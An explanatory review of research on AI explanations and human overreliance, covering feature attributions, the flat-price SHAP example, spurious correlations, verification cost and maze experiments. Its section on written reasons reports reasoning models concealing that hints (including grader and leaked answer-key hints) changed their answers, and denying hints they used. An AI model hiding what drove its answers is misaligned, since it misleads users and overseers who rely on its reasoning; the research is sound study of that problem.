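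Shallow reading can't fully explain this, however. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues had 26 people talk through their decisions, which forces them to pay some attention. Half predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI that was right on ten of them. For half of the cases, they saw a feature attribution, which was a bar chart for incomes or highlighted words for biographies. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

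| | Alone | With attributions | With similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

The difference came mainly from the AI's mistakes. Across both tasks, participants gave the right answer 16 times out of 78 when wrong advice came with an attribution, and 34 times out of 78 when it came with similar cases. Working alone, they had been right about 44% of the time on these decisions, so similar cases left their accuracy roughly unchanged and attributions made it much worse. Attributions had a small advantage when the AI was right and the person had at first been wrong. People switched to the right answer 25 times out of 35 with attributions, compared with 26 out of 42 with similar cases.

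These results also count against confirmation as a complete explanation. In 31 of the cases with wrong advice and an attribution, the participant had been right when working alone, so the advice contradicted their earlier answer. Participants gave up their correct answer in 18 of these 31 cases. In eight of the 18, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation reasonable, and in four, they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the advice.

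Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which people overruled the AI, based on the recordings. Some had a strong answer of their own, some objected to a reason in the explanation, and some noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable in that case. Attributions seemed to weaken people's own answers, because the highlights drew their eyes before they had read the text. One participant said that the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading. People also noticed few signs of unreliability in the attributions. The similar cases sometimes gave a very clear sign, because people could see that the AI had been wrong about both of them. This happened in 23 of the 78 cases with wrong advice and never when the advice was right, and participants answered 20 of the 23 correctly.

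The similar cases gave people true answers that the attributions left out, an advantage that has little to do with explaining the AI. But people must have done more than copy the answer of the most similar case, because that would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time. The sample was small, and most participants knew machine learning well. The experiment shows that attributions led to more errors than similar cases did, but because no group saw the recommendation alone, it doesn't show how many of those errors the recommendation would have caused by itself. Asking people to think aloud may also have made the problem look smaller than it is. When 11 people thought aloud during Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, most preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had.

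Together, the experiments suggest several causes. Explanations raise trust, but how many errors people catch depends on what the explanation contains. An attribution can draw attention away from the case while giving readers little reason to object to the advice, so people without a firm view of their own accept it.

### When explanations turn people against good advice

Explanations can also make people less willing to follow the AI. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured how much weight people gave to each piece of information before, during and after using an AI. In the first experiment, 607 members of the public decided whether to lend money to borrowers who might keep it all. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. In half the conditions,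 they also saw an explanation of how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Everyone then judged the first ten borrowers again without help.

The explanations reduced the weight people gave to the AI's prediction by 26.8% and increased the weight they gave to competitiveness, which the AI treated as a strong sign that a borrower would not repay. When the AI predicted that the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations still refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so people who gave it extra weight were in effect counting it twice. Overall, people with explanations were accurate 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those without. After the AI's help ended, they were still less accurate, at 56.5% compared with 62.7%.

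Participants already suspected that competitive borrowers were a bad risk, and the explanations strengthened that belief. The explanations did less to correct another belief. Participants had at first relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, although this trait hardly affected the AI's predictions. They gave it less weight while they could see the explanations, but went back to relying on it afterwards.

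A second experiment tested this pattern with 153 property professionals, who estimated the asking prices of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. They also stated how much they thought a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered the price per square metre. Those who saw predictions with explanations later changed these beliefs by €299 on average, compared with €165 for those who saw predictions alone. Beliefs moved about 50% further towards the explanation when it agreed with the person on whether a feature raised or lowered the price. When people were confident in their beliefs, the shift was about three times as large if the explanation agreed with them as if it disagreed. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. Some of the difference may be reasonable caution, since an expert who is sure of a fact has grounds to doubt a system that contradicts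 it.

The professionals also applied what they had learned to a market where it might not apply. At the end, they priced a flat without the AI's help in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average of €3,140, against €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. In a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600. The estimates of those who had seen explanations were not significantly more or less accurate than those of the other groups.

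## Why does an explanation often fail to show when the model is wrong?

Even someone who studies an explanation closely and understands all of it may find no sign that the model is wrong, so shallow reading is only part of the reason people accept wrong advice. Most explanation methods identify what influenced an output, but a person deciding whether to follow the advice needs to know under what conditions that output is wrong.

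Fok and Weld also distinguish between explaining how a model reached an answer and helping a person verify it. They consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model largely irrelevant for decisions about single cases.

### An accurate explanation of a wrong price

Suppose that a model estimates the price of a flat in euros from its floor area in square metres and its number of bathrooms:

price = 100,000 + 4,000 × area + 20,000 × bathrooms

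The average flat has 60 square metres and one bathroom, so the average estimate is 360,000. The estimate for a flat with 80 square metres and two bathrooms is 460,000. A feature attribution has to divide the extra 100,000 between floor area and number of bathrooms.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation starts from the average estimate, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected estimate. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's changes. Revealing the area first raises the expected price from 360,000 to 440,000, and revealing the bathrooms then raises it to 460,000. In the opposite order, the bathrooms raise it to 380,000 and the area then raises it to 460,000. Either way, the area adds 80,000 and the bathrooms add 20,000.

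The order makes no difference here for two reasons. The model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The example also assumes that the inputs are independent. If larger flats tended to have more bathrooms, learning the area would also change the number of bathrooms one would expect. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of each input is simply:

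attribution = weight × (value − average value)

This gives 4,000 × (80 − 60) = 80,000 for the area and 20,000 × (2 − 1) = 20,000 for the bathrooms.

Now suppose that another flat has the same area and the same number of bathrooms, but a ruined roof.

| | Flat in good condition | Flat with a ruined roof |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Attribution to area | +80,000 | +80,000 |
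| Attribution to bathrooms | +20,000 | +20,000 |
| Actual price | 460,000 | 300,000 |

The explanation for the flat with the ruined roof is faithful, because the two inputs moved the estimate by exactly the amounts it shows, but the estimate is still 160,000 too high. The attributions add up to the difference between this estimate and the average one, and the calculation doesn't use the actual price. Any explanation computed only from the model and its inputs has the same problem. Two cases with identical inputs get identical explanations, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

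The attributions could still show a buyer who has seen the roof that the model did not take the roof into account. But a list of the model's inputs would show that too, and the buyer would have to read it only once. Decision researchers call it the broken-leg problem when a person knows something relevant that the model does not use. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) retells the example behind the name. Even if a model predicts people's weekly trips to the cinema well, you should ignore its prediction for someone you know has a broken leg in a full cast.

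### Unusual cases

A model can also be wrong about a case unlike those it learned from, even when its inputs include everything that matters. The model in the example would price a flat with 30 square metres and five bathrooms at 320,000, with attributions of −120,000 for the area and +80,000 for the bathrooms. Both attributions are correct, but neither shows that such a flat is very unusual. To find that out, someone has to calculate separately how common the combination is in the training data.

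Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's large mistake on an unusual case when they can see exactly how the model works. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Some saw a "clear" model with all its weights, while others saw a "black box" that showed only the estimate. The clear display was as faithful as an explanation can be, because it showed the model itself. The model used either two inputs, floor area and bathrooms, or eight. The researchers designed the two-input and eight-input versions to give the same estimates for nearly all the flats, so differences in people's answers came from the display.

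In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would estimate for each flat, saw its actual estimate, and then gave their own. Those who saw the clear two-input model guessed its estimates most accurately, so they had understood it. But on ordinary flats, they followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although everyone would have done better by copying the model.

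The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres). Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it estimated the price at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who saw a clear model stayed closer to this figure than those who saw a black box. Those who saw the clear two-input model estimated $1.48 million on average, even though their screens showed the weight that caused the mistake. A second experiment, with all prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

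In a third experiment, people estimated the prices of all the flats before they saw any model, and the clear model no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the display of weights had distracted people from the odd layout. People who could predict the model's estimate might also have anchored on a figure that was too high.

The fourth experiment therefore left out the guessing step and warned half the participants whenever a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those with the clear model again corrected the mistakes less than those with the black box. People who got the warning corrected the mistakes more, and did about as well with the clear model as with the black box. The warning helped because it pointed out flats where the estimate was likely to be wrong, even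 though it didn't explain how the model worked.

These experiments used laypeople and simple models, and the evidence on large mistakes comes from only three unusual flats. Two were invented, so they had no actual price, and the third was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In each of the first two experiments, people who saw a model were less accurate about this real flat than people who worked without one, and those with a clear model were less accurate than those with a black box. The display hardly affected accuracy on ordinary flats. In the first experiment, the average errors under the four displays differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price.

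### Shortcuts that users don't recognise

Some models get the right answer for a bad reason. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. For example, a model might learn to detect arthritis from a tag that one hospital puts on its X-rays, and then fail at a hospital that doesn't use the tag. An explanation that exposed the shortcut would help show when the model will be wrong.

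Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. They trained image models to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

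When an image contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty models usually highlighted it, but heatmaps from sound models often did too. The researchers scored how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with a maximum score of 1. On the dog pictures, four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for models that ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the model relied on it.

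Heatmaps also revealed little about the tag when the user looked only at images without it, as someone who didn't suspect the tag might do. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no heatmap method exposed it reliably. Real shortcuts can also be hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner that took the image.

They also tested two other types of explanation. Concept activation measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as "stripes", so it can find a shortcut only if the user thinks to ask about it. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output. In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. On the scale, 1 meant "definitely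 not" and 5 meant "definitely". The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Faulty model, user not told | Faulty model, user told | Sound model, user not told | Sound model, user told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

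Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they knew about possible shortcuts and had concept activation to test for them. The explanations helped the others somewhat, lowering their median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, but a 3 means they were undecided. Training-point ranking lowered the sound model's rating just as much.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some types of explanation may be effective. Both papers compare explanations from faulty and sound models, whereas a user normally has only one model. Müller's review found that heatmaps often help people discover what a model has wrongly learned. That finding is easier to reconcile with these results, because Adebayo and colleagues agree that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the user already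 suspects.

### Explanations that are true only nearby

Explanations of complex models are usually approximations. LIME and SHAP, two common attribution methods, both fit a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The simple model can be accurate for that case but misleading for others.

Suppose the flat-price model counted floor area only up to 100 square metres. A local explanation for the flat with 80 square metres would correctly show that another square metre adds 4,000 euros to the estimate. A user who applied this to a flat with 120 square metres and two bathrooms would expect an estimate of 620,000 euros, but the model would estimate 540,000. If this limit made the model undervalue large flats, the explanation for the smaller flat would not reveal the error.

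### Written reasons that leave out the real one

Language models can also give reasons that do not match what produced their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) first showed this for reasoning traces (chains of thought). They added a bias to the prompt, for instance by attributing one of the answers to an authority. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them, so the reader could not tell from it what had caused the answer.

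Researchers have since repeated this kind of test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning traces before they answer. According to research summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models are more faithful than other language models but far from perfect. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint, although they had demonstrably used one.

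Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7% of the traces did, with a range from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The type of hint made a large difference:

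| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint only changed the order of the options and rarely affected the answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.

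These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, possibly because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. A second scoring method raised the overall share of traces that mentioned the hint from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even then, about one trace in six did not mention a hint that had led the model to a wrong answer.

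A rough keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Many people see only the final answer or a summary of the trace, so a faithful trace might not help them.

A hint in a test question is easy to spot, but an AI assistant in an office may be influenced in the same way by emails or notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. Sometimes this was a plain summary in the user's message, and sometimes it was raw material, such as emails, that the model received through a software tool. The researchers then took the answers that matched the preference and checked whether the trace recorded a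 decision to tailor them.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Answers that followed the preference without recording the decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools than with user messages. Telling the models to state the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed because such unrecorded decisions became more common with user messages, which did not make the traces more informative.

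Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It usually also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, and in one answer it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument is coherent by itself, so a user who asked only one of the questions would have no reason to suspect a problem.

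By this test, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of the pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. Such contradictions are rare in some models, but those models' reasoning may still be unfaithful in other ways. A contradiction also doesn't always prove that a model made up reasons for an answer it had already settled on, because changing the order of the names may change which facts the model recalls. However, the researchers found some evidence that this isn't the full explanation.

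### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests with hints confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, since a short text can't list everything that influenced a large neural network. They had three small models answer each question many times and checked whether any of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They also found that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

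Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss such traces as fiction. It is less reassuring for someone judging a single answer, who normally reads one trace, not 16. If that trace omits the hint that led the model to a wrong answer, the reader misses the most useful warning, even if the rest is accurate.

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen language models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

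gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. A model's explanations of its own answers were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

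This test measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answer, not whether that answer is correct. A reader with a perfect explanation of the flat-price model could predict that it would value the flat with the ruined roof at 460,000, but would not learn from the explanation that the price is wrong.

### What developers can find across many cases

Defenders of explanations can reply that we shouldn't expect an explanation of one case to reveal an error, but that developers can look for patterns across hundreds of cases and repair the model before anyone relies on it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may well be useful for this, and limit their criticism to decisions about single cases.

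Developers also have two advantages over the person receiving the advice. They often know the right answers, and they can change an input and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of testing in *Would this change your answer?* Their AI system looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, guesses at possible causes and tests each guess by editing the prompt.

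The language model Gemma 3 explained code containing a function that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called the function's two settings "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. This supports warning users that the model may misread code with misleading names. A complete investigation of this kind costs about one to two dollars.

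Explanations alone were much less useful than the experiment that produced the finding. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI system a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. They then added one of three tools that interpret activity inside the model, but none improved the predictions. The tools' output often included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers deliberately trained a hidden quirk into a model, so they may work better on some faults than on others.

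Experts can misread explanations too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted two popular explanation tools too much and misused them. A developer can test the guesses an explanation suggests before acting on them, but an inspector checking one circuit board or a doctor seeing one patient seldom has the time or the means to do that.

### What a statement of failure conditions would contain

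What developers learn can still reach the user, if they write down the conditions under which the model tends to be wrong. For the flat-price model, such a statement might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevant facts that the model does not use | The condition of the building, including the roof |
| Range of cases in the test data | 30 to 120 square metres, with one or two bathrooms |
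| Size of errors within that range | Half of the estimates were within 20,000 euros of the sale price, and one in 20 was wrong by more than 80,000 |
| Groups with larger errors | Estimates for ground-floor flats were 30,000 euros too high on average |
| What the user should do | Inspect the roof, and ask for a separate valuation if there are more than two bathrooms |

Developers have to compare estimates with actual sale prices to fill in the rows on errors, and the attributions don't include those prices. The rows describe groups of flats, so they give the user a reason for caution but can't show whether a particular estimate is wrong. A confidence score for each estimate could help the user judge that, if developers have checked the scores against real outcomes.

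Software could check some of these conditions automatically. It could compare every new flat with the range of the test data and show a warning when the flat falls outside that range, much like the message about unusual flats in the New York experiment. Somebody would still have to inspect the roof, because the model has no data on its condition.

A statement like this can include only failures that someone has already found. If nobody has noticed that an X-ray model depends on the type of scanner, the statement won't mention scanners, and the model may perform well in every test that uses images from the same machines.

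## When is checking an explanation quicker than doing the task?

Checking an explanation is quicker than doing the task when an answer takes a long time to find but little time to test. For example, finding a path through a large maze may take minutes, but anyone can quickly trace a path that's already drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. With most explanations in research on AI advice, such as highlighted phrases or bar charts, the user still has to do much of the original work to find out whether the explanation supports the right answer.

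Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether a recommendation is right. When it is high, people who know how to check the AI's advice may still decide not to.

### Doing, checking or accepting

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against benefits when they decide how to use advice, though not always consciously. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's recommendation, or accept it without checking. Doing the task or checking the recommendation takes effort but offers some protection against the AI's mistakes. Accepting it takes almost no effort, but the person gets the answer wrong whenever the AI does.

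On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, so it should fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable. For instance, few people would send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

On this account, explanations also made so little difference in earlier experiments partly because, in many of the tasks, checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the problem. Reading an AI's written argument about a passage took roughly as much effort as reading the passage. To check a list of the ingredients in a photographed meal, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was no easier than judging the meal directly. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, were so easy that an explanation could save little effort. These comparisons are the researchers' judgements, since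 they did not measure the effort that the earlier tasks required.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formal rule for the simpler choice between accepting the advice and solving the task. A person who wants the best expected result should accept if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and solving the task takes effort worth 2 points. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.10, so someone who is right 85% of the time should accept advice from any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. Overreliance can therefore be rational even for people who know they are better than the AI. The rule covers only accepting the advice or solving the task, and an explanation can change the decision by adding a third option, checking the AI's answer,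 that takes little effort.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes because they could easily vary the difficulty. Participants recruited online saw a maze with four possible exits and had to choose the one that could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The usual explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

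The small mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the large ones 50 by 50. The five studies had 731 participants in all, and some participants' results appear in more than one study.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the path | The path reduced overreliance only in large mazes |
| 2 | 170 new, 170 from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
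| 3 | 31 new, 255 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the display made a mistake | Overreliance was lowest with the most obvious display |
| 4 | 114 | Pay per correct maze, and whether people saw the path | Higher pay and the path each reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size, or the form of the explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations of harder mazes and for explanations that were easier to read |

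In the first study, people who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. In large mazes it reduced overreliance, and an unplanned analysis found that it also raised accuracy.

The written directions in the second study gave the same route in words, such as "left, up, right, up". Readers had to match each word to a step in the maze, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation. Seeing an explanation therefore did not, by itself, help people or make them more trusting.

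The third study added two displays for large mazes. One stopped the highlighted path at the wall that the AI had crossed, and the other continued it past the wall in blue. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each. The display also did the checking for them, because the software has to detect that the path is illegal to change its colour at the wall. It could then withhold the suggestion instead of displaying it.

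In the fourth study, people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned 50 cents, which is consistent with overreliance being partly a decision about effort.

The fifth study measured how much people would pay for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or earn less and also see an explanation. The first offer with an explanation was 50 credits. The next offer was lower if they took the explanation and higher if they refused it. After five choices, the study used the number of credits a person would give up as the explanation's value. This value was about 17 credits higher for medium mazes than for small ones, and about 19 credits higher for highlighted paths than for written directions. 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, so the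 sums were tiny.

### What the maze studies leave open

The results fit the cost-benefit account well, and the researchers preregistered their hypotheses for every study except the third. But they mainly measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and they did not use measured checking times to test the account. They assumed that large mazes were hard to solve and that highlighted paths were easy to check, which is reasonable for mazes but harder to judge for other tasks.

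Before the maze studies, the same researchers began two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped early because there seemed to be no large effect. They attribute this to the passages being easy to skim, even in the long version with five paragraphs, and at least 17 of 57 people in one group reported skimming, scanning or searching. That may be right, but almost any null result could be explained afterwards by calling the task too easy or the explanation too hard. A stronger test would first time both the task and the check, then predict where the explanation will help.

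Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that this line of research measured only overreliance and did not record what people would have answered without the AI. A participant who chose the same wrong exit as the AI may have done so anyway. Their own experiment, with 274 people, compared advice alone with advice accompanied by feature attributions, examples or both. None of the explanations improved reliance. Those with examples were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. Making an explanation easier to understand may therefore not improve reliance unless it also makes the answer easier to check.

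### Explanations as certificates

Fok and Weld claim more generally that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check even though the problem is slow to solve.

One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, and no known method is fast for all large networks. But checking a finished colouring takes only one comparison per link, so a network with 40 links needs 40 comparisons. A highlighted path through a maze is also quick to check, because the checking time depends on the length of the path and not on the number of dead ends.

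The same form of explanation can let a user check one answer without redoing the task, but not another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

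Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone:

| | Did better than either alone | Did better than either alone, but also without the explanation | Did not do better than either alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

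The five successes came from quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, the mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people answered with an interactive language model. The other results came from tasks such as predicting income and reoffending, judging reviews, and deciding on medical treatment.

### How much the table proves

The split is perfect, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves after the results were known, and some cases could have been classified differently. For example, they classed a task about the fat content of meals as one without verification, though a user could sometimes notice a mistake by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

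They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, which makes it hard to fill in a yes-or-no column objectively. For example, a maze path with the last tenth missing would still save the user most of the work. Some explanations let the user verify only one of the possible answers. If the question is whether a maze has any route to the exit, a valid path proves that it does, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them doesn't show whether either of the other two is nearer.

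The 21 failures could have causes other than poor verifiability. In many studies, such as Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so even a somewhat useful explanation could fail this test.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is a partial counterexample. People who saw similar cases were more accurate than either the AI or people alone, although similar cases can't prove that an answer is right. Fok and Weld mention this study but leave it out of the table. They accept that an explanation can help by revealing an obvious sign that the model is unreliable, but they think this seldom happens, because a wrong answer often comes with a credible reason. A user who does reject the advice because the reason is bad still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

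Explanations that point to the evidence may not help even in tasks with long documents, where they would seem useful. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) asked people to check legal claims against contracts. Neither highlighted text nor examples from the training data improved people's decisions over the AI's prediction and confidence score alone. AI help, with or without explanations, did not make people faster unless it also made their decisions worse.

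This result is also inconclusive. The experiment made people spend at least 90 seconds on each case to encourage careful work, which limited how much time a highlight could save. Highlights may also let people check only some of the answers, since a single clause can show that a contract supports a claim but not that the contract never mentions the subject.

Mazes are a favourable case, and Fok and Weld call them unusual. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Helena Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation methods that are much less work to check than the task itself, and suggests that some may need to be built. The maze studies are good evidence that such explanations would reduce overreliance, but not that existing methods provide them. A method may also suit only some tasks, as with the language-model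 explanations that helped people with law-school questions but not with visual puzzles.

### A model of time and accuracy

A small model with invented figures shows how quick a check has to be to save time. Suppose a person checks every recommendation, accepts those that seem right and redoes the rest without help.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of the AI's recommendations that are right | 0.8 |
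| f | Share of right recommendations that the person wrongly rejects | 0.1 |
| r | Share of wrong recommendations that the person catches | 0.5 |
| h | Share of redone cases that the person gets right | 0.8 |

The share of cases that the person redoes is:

q = af + (1 − a)r = 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18

The person's overall accuracy is:

accuracy = a(1 − f) + qh = 0.72 + 0.144 = 0.864

Out of 100 cases, the person accepts 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and redoes the other 18. They get about 14 of those 18 right, for a total of about 86 right answers.

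Suppose that doing the task alone takes 60 seconds. The average time per case is the inspection time plus 60q, or 10.8 seconds for redoing the rejected cases. If people working alone are also right 80% of the time, the options compare as follows:

| Strategy | Average time per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Do every task alone | 60 seconds | 80% |
| Check, with 55 seconds of inspection | 65.8 seconds | 86.4% |
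| Check, with 10 seconds of inspection | 20.8 seconds | 86.4% |
| Accept everything | Almost none | 80% |

Checking saves time over working alone if inspecting the explanation takes less than 60 × (1 − 0.18) = 49.2 seconds. An explanation that takes 55 seconds to inspect is quicker than the task itself, but the person still takes longer overall because they also have to redo some cases. Many of the earlier experiments were probably close to this situation, if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about the effort those experiments required.

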